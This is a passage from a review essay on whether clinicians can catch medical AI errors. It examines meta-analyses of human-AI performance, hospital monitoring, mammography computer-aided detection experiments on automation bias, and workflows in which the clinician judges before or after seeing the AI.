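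Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) gives two reasons physicians may worsen AI's results. People tend to override an algorithm even after learning that it is more accurate than they are, and highly trained experts do this most. Physicians who rely on AI may also lose the skills they need to correct it. As evidence that AI can be more accurate, the essay cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases. A group of 20 internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302 cases. Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations and that physicians matched or beat AI in a few recent studies. Two of the four have financial interests in AI. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI venture, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

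John Whyte, the American Medical Association's chief executive, took the opposite position that month in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). He insisted that physicians "have to be in the loop" and doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. He may well be right about what patients want, but their wishes don't affect whether a physician would catch the model's errors.

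Robert Wachter, a physician who has written a book on medical AI, concedes more in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026). He accepts that doctors may sometimes get in the way of an AI that has a curated set of facts, but objects that the essay undervalues what physicians do beyond diagnosis and choosing treatment. Emanuel and co-author Abe Baker-Butler respond in the same article with a study of 461 real visits, in which an AI questioned patients in an online chat and physicians then saw them with access to its treatment recommendations. The physicians' own recommendations were still worse than the AI's. This is evidence that a physician at the end of the process can lower its quality, but it's unclear whether the physicians rejected good recommendations or never read them.

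Better recommendations also don't necessarily make patients healthier, as the physician Sumant Ranji argues in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*. In a randomized trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, a language model improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans but had no effect on treatment failure. The clinicians in that trial used the AI as an aid, so it doesn't test what AI would do alone. The simulated cases that Emanuel and colleagues mostly rely on don't test that either.

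### What studies of joint performance have found

The main statistical support for reassignment comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 in medicine and other fields. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores), with a correction for small samples.

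When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either (g = 0.46), but when the AI alone outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). For example, people classified 81% of bird images correctly, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as clinicians usually do.

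Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern for generative AI in 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. AI agents did nearly all the searching, reading and data extraction. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes include a test of the AI alone. People and AI did relatively well together when they handled different parts of the task. That favours Rajpurkar and Topol's view, but Vaccaro and colleagues call the finding exploratory, because experiments that divided the work may differ from the rest in other ways. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments had assigned separate subtasks in advance, and their average gain was not statistically significant.

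The evidence on clinicians is more limited. In the trial by Goh and colleagues (2024), GPT-4 barely improved physicians' scores but did far better alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that 26 senior physicians and 24 in training had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Those with GPT-4 took 519 seconds per case and the others 565, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial is now dated because newer models have replaced GPT-4. It also gave physicians a model to consult and did not test whether they would correct a wrong answer shown to them.

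*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten eligible peer-reviewed studies up to June 2025. In two that scored diagnosis and management together, clinicians using a language model scored an average of 4.88 percentage points higher. The prediction interval, the range in which the effect in a new setting would probably fall, ran from a loss of about 32 points to a gain of about 41. The two studies of diagnostic accuracy were compatible with effects ranging from a severe decline to a thirtyfold improvement. Clinicians with AI did not always outperform the AI alone. These results are too uncertain to show whether physicians lower the AI's performance.

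Pooling can also combine results that measure different things. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), a review of 140 studies, warns against combining different clinical tasks, because "effectiveness" meant time saved in some and correct diagnoses in others.

### Why an average is not a catch rate

Even a precise average would leave the catch rate unknown. When a clinician reviews an AI's answers, the number of errors that remain depends on two things:

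remaining errors = AI errors × (1 − catch rate) + correct AI answers × share the clinician wrongly overturns

Suppose an AI is right on 900 of 1,000 cases. A sceptical clinician corrects 40 of its 100 errors but overturns 90 of its correct answers, which leaves 150 errors. A trusting clinician corrects 10 errors and overturns 10 correct answers, which leaves 100, the same as the AI alone. The trusting clinician makes fewer errors overall, but patients might prefer the sceptical one, who catches four times as many AI errors, if those errors are missed cancers and the wrongly overturned answers lead only to an extra scan.

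A small trial from 2021, *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, found almost no overall difference between physicians who saw an AI's list of possible diagnoses and those who didn't (57.4% of cases correct against 56.3%). Physicians who saw the list did better when it included the correct diagnosis (84.1% against 72.7%) and worse when it didn't (30.7% against 38.6%). Both differences could be due to chance, so the trial doesn't establish that the lists misled anyone. But the 30.7% is an estimate of the catch rate, which can't be worked out from the overall score. The lists were wrong in half the cases. If the AI were more accurate, its errors would count for less in the average, and any harm they caused would be even harder to see.

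An average also doesn't show which patients the errors affect. Amoei and colleagues point out that two models could each be right nine times in ten, but only one of them might be right about the patients whom a hospital's clinicians misdiagnose.

The meta-analyses therefore support Emanuel and colleagues only on the point that a person's final decision can do more harm than good when the AI is the better performer. They don't establish that people fail to notice the AI's mistakes, since a person working with the AI can also do worse than the AI alone by rejecting good advice.

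### Looking for failures across many patients

The case for monitoring is that clinicians' attention is limited. *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, a *JAMA* commentary (Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter, 2024), describes vigilance as an unreliable safeguard and suggests designs that would support it. AHRQ describes a "vigilance decrement", in which people who use a system that rarely errs pay less attention over time and miss the few errors that occur. This would make a more accurate AI harder to supervise. Christopher Myers, a professor at Johns Hopkins, calls the burden that such tools put on physicians "almost superhuman" (Johns Hopkins Medicine, *Rx*, 2025).

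In *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) give the example of a specialist who scans a patient's thyroid and sees a harmless cyst, but the AI flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag could lead to unnecessary care. Overriding it means documenting the reasons, reassuring the patient and risking liability if the AI turns out to be right. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that relying on clinicians to catch AI errors shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors who are already short of time.

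The law professor Nicholson Price proposes that hospitals give clinicians clear and limited checking duties, backed by training and continuous monitoring. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), Price's longer-term aim is medical AI that doesn't depend on constant supervision by clinicians. This brings the proposal close to reassignment. For monitoring, AHRQ recommends that hospitals define what counts as an AI-related safety event, give staff a way to report worrying outputs, and compare the system's real performance with the developer's figures.

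One clinician sees too few cases to make that comparison. Suppose a group of hospitals replaces its scanners and the AI's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%. A radiologist who reads 20 cancers a year would expect the AI to miss two before the change and four after it. But even if nothing had changed, the AI would miss four or more in about 13% of years by chance, so the radiologist has little reason to suspect a fault. Among 500 cancers across the group, the expected number of misses rises from 50 to 100, an increase too large to be plausibly due to chance. The group can also check whether the extra misses come from one type of scanner, and can count cancers that were found months later at another hospital.

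A real example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) cites an independent evaluation of the model, which hospitals had already adopted widely. The evaluation found that the model had low sensitivity, distinguished poorly between patients with and without sepsis, and could generate a heavy load of alerts.

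Monitoring does little about an isolated error. If one drafted letter gives a patient ten times the right dose, the hospital's error rate barely moves, and the patient may take the drug long before anyone calculates that rate. Rare harms also take many cases to detect. Amoei and colleagues estimate that experts must review about 1,000 cases to expect ten examples of a serious harm that occurs in about 1% of cases, and 100,000 if the harm occurs once in 10,000 cases.

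Some errors are never counted. A patient who takes an unnecessary drug and stays well looks like a success. If a hospital scores the AI by how often clinicians agree with it, every double fault, where both make the same error, counts as a correct answer. A fall in the AI's error rate can also mislead, because the remaining errors may have shifted to patients whom clinicians also misjudge. Amoei and colleagues call this shift complementarity drift.

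Monitoring therefore needs a reliable way to find out what was wrong with enough patients, and someone with the authority to switch the system off. The case for monitoring would be much weaker if hospitals that monitored their AI found and fixed failures no sooner than hospitals that didn't. There is little evidence either way. El Arab and colleagues found that the 25 reviews they examined consistently recommended monitoring, but that there was little mature evidence from routine care and hospitals had few agreed thresholds for acting. Only six of the 140 studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed proposed ongoing monitoring.

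### Where the four views part

A hospital could combine several of these approaches, for example by having clinicians judge first and monitoring the results. But the views still conflict on questions that experiments can settle, such as how marks on an image affect a radiologist's search for disease. If radiologists overlook unmarked cancers that they would have found alone, the deciding clinician is a weaker safeguard than supporters of that view assume, and it becomes important to know which cancers they overlook.

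Advocates of redesign expect clinicians to avoid such losses if they judge the case before seeing the AI's answer. Emanuel and colleagues have less reason to care about the order, since a physician who is worse than the AI may overrule its correct answers either way. The success of redesign also depends on whether two readers stay independent once each knows the other will look, and on whether they make errors on different patients.

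Better presentation of AI advice could improve joint decisions if explanations or warnings helped clinicians tell good advice from bad. The evidence from the meta-analyses is mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations in 2024, but in 2026 they found that people gained more from AI when its output included explanations. Neither result is specific to cases where the AI was wrong.

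People disagree about whether clinicians still respond to important alerts after dismissing many irrelevant ones, and whether a doctor who signs a drafted note or letter has actually reviewed it. Strong and colleagues found 11 studies of administrative and documentation tools, all of which relied on a person to review and approve the AI's output, and they warn that this review can become passive.

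Most of the experiments took place outside ordinary clinical work. People who trust the deciding clinician can argue that doctors are more careful when they are responsible for a real patient than they are in a laboratory. Advocates of monitoring expect doctors to be less careful in practice, because after months of using a system that is usually right, and with a full list of patients to see, they have less time and less reason to look for its mistakes.

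## Marks on images: missed findings and false alarms

Radiologists were reading mammograms marked by software long before the current generation of AI. The FDA approved this software, known as computer-aided detection (CAD), in 1998. A radiologist using it could recall a healthy woman because of a false mark, or miss a cancer they would otherwise have found because the software did not mark it. Experiments in breast screening suggest that experienced radiologists reject false marks more reliably than they find unmarked cancers.

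### The rise of computer-aided detection

Early experiments suggested that computer marks could help radiologists find more cancers. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 past mammograms, 31 of them from women whose cancer was found only after a normal screening result. With the marks, the radiologists identified 42% of the cancers, compared with 32% without them. They also recalled more of the healthy women, 24% with the marks and 17% without.

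US radiologists used CAD for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms in 2001 (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, 2015). Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payments for CAD in 2002. By 2008, radiologists were using CAD for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

Evidence from ordinary practice came after most of this growth had begun. Fenton, Taplin and colleagues (2007), in *Influence of computer-aided detection on performance of screening mammography*, studied 222,135 women screened at 43 US facilities between 1998 and 2002. After seven of the facilities introduced CAD, their specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and biopsies rose by about 20%. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, which could be due to chance, and cancers found per 1,000 mammograms barely changed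 (4.15 before and 4.20 after). Radiologists had to consider about 2,000 false marks for every cancer the software marked, according to NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007).

Lehman and colleagues then analysed 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists had read between 2003 and 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, and specificity was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without it. They did not find the extra recalls that Fenton and colleagues had reported, perhaps because radiologists had learned to dismiss false marks, though the switch from film to digital images may also have contributed. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms with or without CAD, which was costing the US more than $400 million a year.

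These studies undermined the assumption that a radiologist with sensitive software must find more cancers than one without it. Lehman and colleagues calculate that, at the most optimistic estimate, the software would help find one extra cancer per 1,000 women. To find it, radiologists would have to act on one correct mark and dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false ones.

CAD did better in an English trial of 31,057 women, where one reader with CAD detected virtually the same share of cancers as two readers without it (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008, *Single Reading with Computer-Aided Detection for Screening Mammography*). Two readers usually find more cancers than one, so the software probably helped the single reader.

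The US data also contained a hint that CAD could make radiologists miss cancers. Among 107 radiologists who sometimes read with CAD and sometimes without, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. Lehman and colleagues urge caution about this comparison, which covers only some of the radiologists. Half of these radiologists used CAD for at least 93% of their mammograms, and they may have chosen it for the harder ones. To test whether the radiologists overlooked unmarked cancers, researchers need a set of mammograms for which they know what the software missed.

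### Cancers without a mark

*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) gives the full results of the experiment outlined earlier, in which one group of readers used a detection tool and another did not. The team chose 60 mammograms, 30 of them with cancer. The tool had correctly marked 10 of the cancers and missed the other 20. Of those 20 mammograms, 11 had marks only in the wrong place and nine had no marks.

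Twenty readers (12 radiologists, seven radiographers and one breast clinician) from three British screening centres read the set with the tool's output. All had used the tool in an earlier trial, in which it missed around three cancers in ten. The team did not warn them that the tool would now miss two in three, and made the new set resemble the old ones so that the readers would not notice. The readers recalled only 52% of the women with cancer. This was so low that the team recruited 19 other readers to judge the same mammograms without the tool.

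The table gives the share of correct decisions, in which the reader recalled a woman with cancer or did not recall a healthy one.

| Mammograms | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks (9) | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy, with false marks (12) | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy, no marks (18) | 94% | 88% |

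When the tool failed to mark a cancer, readers using it recalled the patient for further tests less than half as often as readers without it. False marks on healthy women's images did no visible harm.

Six senior readers looked at the 30 cancers again after learning where each one was, and the team concluded from their comments that six were probably invisible on the mammogram. With those six cancers excluded, readers recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers with the tool and 54% without it. They recalled 55% of the wrongly marked cancers with the tool and 67% without it. Both differences were statistically significant, but only five unmarked cancers remained.

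A bigger weakness is that the team could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because it planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. Readers with the tool recalled fewer women in every row of the table, including women whose cancers the tool had marked correctly, so they may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. The odds of a recall were roughly twice as high without the tool in four of the five rows, and about three times as high for unmarked cancers. Excluding the invisible cancers lowers the last figure to about 2.4. The effect on unmarked cancers may therefore be less distinctive than the percentages suggest.

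*How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalyzes the earlier trial and avoids this problem by comparing the same readers' decisions with and without the tool. The 50 readers had each judged 180 mammograms both ways, in random order. On average, the tool made no difference. But for the 44 less accurate readers, it raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points on the 45 easier cancers. For the six most accurate readers, it lowered sensitivity by 14.5 points on the 15 hardest cancers. The tool could hurt the best readers most because they could find difficult cancers without it. The analysis was exploratory, and the team chose how to group the readers and cancers after fitting its model to the data.

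In all these experiments, readers were told to look at the films as usual before looking at the tool's output, but they didn't have to record a judgement at that point. They noted their findings on a paper copy of the mammogram that already carried the marks. A firmer rule might have helped, since laboratory participants in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* missed fewer cancers when they had to search before any marks appeared.

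Readers also failed to notice that the tool was missing about twice the share of cancers it had missed in the earlier trial. Ten of the 20 who used it in the 2004 experiment completed a questionnaire afterwards. Four thought it had missed the same share of cancers in both studies, and five found the marks more useful than in the earlier trial because fewer were distracting.

### The same asymmetry with modern AI

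Today's software is much more accurate than the tool in those experiments. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested a current commercial AI system with 10 readers from England's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 mammograms without AI, then again with it at least six weeks later. The AI marked every region that it scored 10 or higher out of 100 for suspicion. The team deliberately included 14 mammograms with cancers that the AI missed and 14 from healthy women for whom it raised a false alarm. The AI was right on the other 32.

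On the 14 cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it, so a typical reader found five or six of them instead of about ten. Where the AI raised a false alarm, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%.

Surprisingly, false alarms made readers less likely to recall healthy women. In one example, reproduced in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the AI put three marks on a healthy woman's mammogram, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall without the AI, but only two did with it, perhaps because the low scores reassured them. Readers were also wrong about most of these healthy women without the AI, which left it little room to make their decisions worse. The experiment was therefore better suited to detecting harm from the AI's misses than from its false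 alarms.

Everyone also read without AI first, so practice or a change in general caution could have affected the second round. Readers who became more reluctant to recall anyone would show both lower sensitivity and higher specificity. But the 32-point loss among the same people agrees with what Alberdi and colleagues found two decades earlier, with a different tool and separate groups of readers.

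Cameras recorded the readers' eye movements during both rounds. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze on one spot) per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. On the false alarms, pauses lasted 0.54 seconds with the AI and 0.56 without it. AuntMinnie and Pesapane report the shorter pauses for the missed cancers, but the team's abstract reports them for the false alarms.

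Taib and colleagues, quoted by Hall (2026) in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, take the lower rate of pauses as a sign that readers searched less and so failed to detect the cancers. The difference is very small, at 11 pauses instead of about 12 over a 25-second reading. Losing one pause in 12 can't easily explain why readers missed nearly half the cancers they had found before, unless the lost pause was usually the one that would have landed on the cancer. The rate is averaged over the whole image, so it doesn't show where the readers looked.

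### Searching less, or seeing and dismissing

Alberdi and colleagues thought some readers in their experiment never looked properly at the cancers the tool had not marked, while others saw them but dismissed them because they were unmarked.

Radiologists sometimes search less of the image when they have AI. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists as they read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. The radiologists' gaze covered 11.1% of the breast area without AI and 9.5% with it. They looked at the cancers for longer with AI, 5.4 seconds compared with 4.4 without it.

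These radiologists became more accurate overall, and their area under the curve (AUC) rose from 0.93 to 0.97. AUC is the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen cancer case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one. Sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2% and specificity from 89.0% to 91.1%, although either change could be due to chance.

A narrower search did no overall harm in this experiment because the AI mostly directed radiologists to the right places. It could still lead them to miss a cancer outside the marked regions, and an average over 75 cancers could hide a few such misses. In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Gommers nevertheless considers the risk from wrong AI information relatively low because several studies have found that AI reads mammograms as well as radiologists do. That accuracy makes AI misses uncommon without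 helping radiologists catch the ones that occur.

How the software displays its marks may also affect the search. According to Hall (2025) in *Mammography Study*, Gommers's radiologists saw an overall risk category for each woman and switched on the marks when they chose to. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, radiologists reading chest X-rays had boxes on the image from the start. They took longer and looked over more of the lungs than they did without the boxes.

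Some evidence also suggests that radiologists see abnormalities and dismiss them. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, had three radiologists read mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer, first without AI and then with it six weeks later. Two of the radiologists read each mammogram separately. With the AI, they withdrew 168 flags and added six. About a third of the withdrawn flags were on mammograms from women with cancer.

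In 161 of the 168 cases, the radiologist had originally rated the finding 3 on a scale from 1 (no lesion) to 5 (definitely malignant). Radiologists almost never withdrew a flag from a finding they had rated 5. This pattern would be expected if they deferred to the AI when they were unsure. But faint findings are also the easiest to overlook in a quick search, and the average reading time fell from 21 seconds to 13. Radiologists may have dismissed some findings and overlooked others because they searched less.

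Treating a missing mark as evidence can be perfectly reasonable. Suppose a tool marks 90% of cancers and also puts marks on half of all healthy women. The evidence from the tool changes the odds of cancer as follows:

odds after a mark = odds before × (0.9 ÷ 0.5) = odds before × 1.8

odds after no mark = odds before × (0.1 ÷ 0.5) = odds before × 0.2

A radiologist who thinks a shadow has a 20% chance of being cancer should raise the estimate to 31% if the tool marks it, and lower it to about 5% if the tool marks nothing. A missing mark changes the odds by a factor of five, while a mark changes them by a factor of less than two, so radiologists are right to pay more attention to missing marks than to marks when using this tool.

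The calculation is wrong for kinds of cancer that the tool often misses. If the tool marks only half of the faint cancers, it leaves them unmarked as often as it leaves healthy women unmarked. The absence of a mark then provides no information, and the radiologist should keep the estimate at 20%. A radiologist who applies the tool's overall accuracy to a faint shadow will lower the estimate to 5% and may send the woman home. Povyakalo and colleagues found that the best readers lost the most accuracy on the hardest cancers.

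### When false alarms do mislead

False alarms can mislead radiologists. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists each rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging findings. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed an AI had produced. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

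When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists were right 19.8% of the time, the moderately experienced 24.8% and the very experienced 45.5%.

These figures don't translate directly into a catch rate for a real product. Sánchez points out that the system was simulated and was wrong on 12 of 40 mammograms. The radiologists also never rated the mammograms without a suggestion, so some of the difference may come from harder images. Choosing the exact category is also a stricter test than deciding whether to recall a woman, because some wrong categories lead to the same care as the correct one.

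In the experiment, inexperienced radiologists were the most vulnerable to false alarms, following suggested categories that were too high significantly more than the other two groups did. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found a similar pattern among nine readers who judged 20 brain-scan cases with and without AI. Of the scans on which the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery), inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without AI and 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced ones.

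Experience doesn't always protect radiologists either. In Bernstein and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment, described earlier, radiologists recommended follow-up scans far more often when the AI wrongly reported an abnormality. That AI assessed each image as a whole, whereas breast screening software marks spots on the images of many healthy women. Radiologists who see such marks all day may learn to give each one little weight. The evidence that an AI's missed findings mislead radiologists more than its false alarms do is therefore strongest for experienced breast radiologists using software that marks images.

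### The cost of a higher threshold

Developers and hospitals choose the threshold score at which an AI flags a finding. Raising the threshold produces fewer false alarms but more misses. This can look like an improvement because overall accuracy depends mostly on the results for healthy women, who greatly outnumber women with cancer.

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues set the AI's threshold to match the specificity of an average radiologist in ordinary screening. The AI alone flagged 69% of the cancers in their set and 4% of the healthy women. Radiologists working without AI found 81% of the cancers but recalled 33% of the healthy women. The team attributes this unusual willingness to recall women to the large number of cancers in the set. With the AI, the radiologists found 75% of the cancers and recalled 14% of the healthy women, so both rates moved towards the AI's. They recalled 71 fewer healthy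 women. They also missed 39 cancers that they had found without AI, and found 16 that they had missed without it.

In the earlier example of 200,000 screened women, a higher threshold could lead to more missed cancers. At the original threshold, the AI flags 900 of the 1,000 women with cancer and 9,950 healthy women. Suppose a hospital raises the threshold, so that sensitivity falls from 90% to 80% and specificity rises from 95% to 98%. The AI then flags only 3,980 healthy women, and its overall accuracy rises from 95.0% to 97.9%, but it leaves 100 more cancers unmarked.

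Suppose that radiologists would recall 90 of those 100 women if the AI marked the cancers, and 71 if they had no AI at all. If they have the AI and it marks nothing, they recall 39. The last two figures are the sensitivities from Taib and colleagues' experiment. Raising the threshold then costs 51 cancers:

cancers lost = (90 − 71) + (71 − 39) = 19 + 32 = 51

Radiologists needed the AI's help to find the first 19 cancers and no longer get it. The other 32 are induced errors, because radiologists would have found those cancers if the hospital had never installed the software. In return, radiologists no longer consider 5,970 false flags, most of which experienced readers might have dismissed anyway. The catch rates come from a small set of difficult mammograms, so the real loss could be much smaller. It could also be larger, because cancer is far rarer in ordinary screening than in these experiments,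 and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, as the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe points out in an editorial that Hall quotes.

A hospital that raises the threshold should also tell its radiologists to rely less on the absence of a mark. In the example, the share of cancers left unmarked doubles while the share of healthy women left unmarked hardly changes, so the absence of a mark is only about half as strong a sign that a woman doesn't have cancer. Radiologists may instead rely on it more, because they see fewer false marks and can't immediately see the extra misses. Similarly, readers found Alberdi and colleagues' tool more useful when it was missing more cancers.

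Taib and colleagues recommend that developers set thresholds to minimise misses, because readers can dismiss false alarms. They add that the number of marks should not increase, since median reading time rose from 25 seconds on mammograms with no marks to 34 seconds on those with four or more. These two aims conflict for any given algorithm, because lowering the threshold adds marks. Developers can achieve both only with an algorithm that is better at telling cancer from healthy tissue.

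Computer-aided detection (CAD) marked images too readily, making thousands of false marks for each extra cancer it might reveal. Radiologists who have to dismiss nearly every mark may dismiss correct ones too. In Alberdi and colleagues' experiment, readers using CAD failed to recall 19% of the women whose cancers it had marked in the right place.

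## Whether forming a judgement before seeing the AI's answer helps

In the mammography experiments, readers who could see the software's marks missed cancers that they or comparable readers had found without the marks. The argument for an AI-second workflow depends on the clinician searching the whole case unaided, recording an answer, and looking again if the AI disagrees.

The clinician must still work out which answer is right, and this step can fail even when everything before it has gone well. A doctor may find the abnormality, write it down, see that the AI disagrees and conclude that the AI knows better. For a yes-or-no question, the catch rate in an AI-second workflow is roughly:

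catch rate = share of the AI's errors that the clinician judged correctly alone × share of those correct answers that the clinician keeps

Suppose an AI is wrong about 100 patients and a clinician working alone is right about 70 of them. A clinician who judges each case first will catch all 70 of those errors only if they keep their correct answers after seeing the AI's. If they abandon three in ten, they catch 49, which is fewer than the 55 that a clinician who saw the AI's answer first might catch, even with a less careful search.

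Recording an answer first is the best-known form of cognitive forcing. Other forms show the AI's answer only on request, or make the user wait while it loads. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) reviews earlier experiments on these designs, mostly with members of the public. In one, people who had to answer first relied less on wrong advice. Another found only marginal gains in accuracy, and a third found no difference between answering before and after seeing the AI's answer. Cognitive forcing also tended to take more time and to make people less willing to work with the AI.

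### Physicians who gave up correct answers

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested what happens when an AI begins to fail. The 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 experienced doctors. Each participant listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal. The team randomly assigned half of the participants to see the AI's recommendation before listening, and the other half to classify each sound before seeing the recommendation.

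The team told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate when its developers validated it, but had actually set its answers in advance. It was correct for nine of the first ten sounds, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that, and none of the last ten.

Across both groups, the accuracy of the final answers fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was wrong about every sound in the last block, so accuracy there is also the catch rate, which was 65% in the AI-first group and 52% in the AI-second group. Half of the sounds were normal and half abnormal, so the AI-second group, which judged first, did barely better than chance.

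Before they saw the AI's recommendation, the AI-second participants were about as accurate in the last block as in the first. Their accuracy in the last block fell only after they saw it. Every correct first answer in that block contradicted the AI, so accuracy could fall only if participants abandoned correct answers. They had listened well enough to answer correctly but then sided with the AI.

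The AI-second group also reported less confidence in its first answers as the blocks went on, although those answers were no worse. Trust in the AI fell too, from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale across both groups, but it took longer to drop. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led participants to doubt their own judgement before they doubted the system.

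After the experiment, only three people in each group (12.5%) mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether anything about the system had changed, 37.5% said that its reliability had declined. The AI-second participants were no more likely to notice the decline than the others, although judging first should have made it easier to notice. A participant who was right about 80% of sounds alone, and whose errors were unrelated to the AI's, would have disagreed with the AI about three of the first ten sounds and eight of the last ten. The AI-second participants may have missed this increase because nobody was counting the disagreements for them.

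Everyone heard the blocks in the same order, but tiredness is unlikely to have contributed to the fall in accuracy because the AI-second group's unaided accuracy stayed steady. This also suggests that the later sounds were not harder. The experiment tested only a fixed decline in the AI's performance. Failures that are intermittent, or that affect only some patients, could be harder to detect.

In the last block, the AI was always wrong, and the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording as an extra sign that the system was broken. They therefore can't separate the effects of these two changes. The AI-second participants also saw the mismatched pictures when they gave their first answers, and still judged the sounds about as well as before. But the mismatch may have made them less sure of those answers once the AI contradicted them.

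The apparent advantage of AI-first is uncertain. The 12.5-point gap in the last block amounts to little more than one of its ten sounds per person. The two groups' results followed significantly different patterns over the four blocks, but the spread of individual scores implies a 95% confidence interval for the last gap of about −2 to 27 points, so it could be due to chance. The experiment is hard to reconcile with the claim that recording a judgement first protects clinicians from a failing AI, though it doesn't establish that judging first does harm. Experienced cardiologists might have been less likely to change their answers. Adjusting for participants' experience did not change the results, but with only 11 experienced doctors, the team had little chance of detecting a difference.

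### Radiologists who kept their first answers

Fogliato and colleagues found almost the opposite behaviour in a study of 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. The radiologists had a median of nine years' experience. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start, while the other eight had to record their findings before they could reveal it.

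The AI-second radiologists changed only 70 of their 10,560 decisions after seeing the AI's output. They revised about 5% of the answers that disagreed with it. Fogliato and colleagues cite research that people resist reversing a decision because they have already put effort into it, look for evidence that confirms it, and tend to feel more regret after a reversal, even when it improves the outcome. Going back over a finished case also interrupts the radiologist's work. The AI-second radiologists found the AI useful for 17% of the images, compared with 36% in the AI-first group, but this difference could be due to chance.

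The AI influenced the AI-first radiologists more than the AI-second radiologists. It scored each finding and put a red triangle beside those that scored 60% or more. The AI-first group reported 20% of the findings that scored 55% to 59% and 48% of those that scored 60% to 65%, a rise of 28 percentage points. The AI-second group's rate rose by 15 points, from 25% to 40%. That group had made nearly all its decisions without seeing any triangles, so its rise mostly reflects real differences between the findings. The extra 13 points in the AI-first group are a fair estimate of the triangle's effect.

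This influence made the radiologists accept more of both the AI's correct answers and its mistakes. For the findings on which experts usually agree, Fogliato and colleagues reported accuracy separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong.

| AI's answer | AI-first radiologists correct | AI-second radiologists correct |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 96% | 94% |
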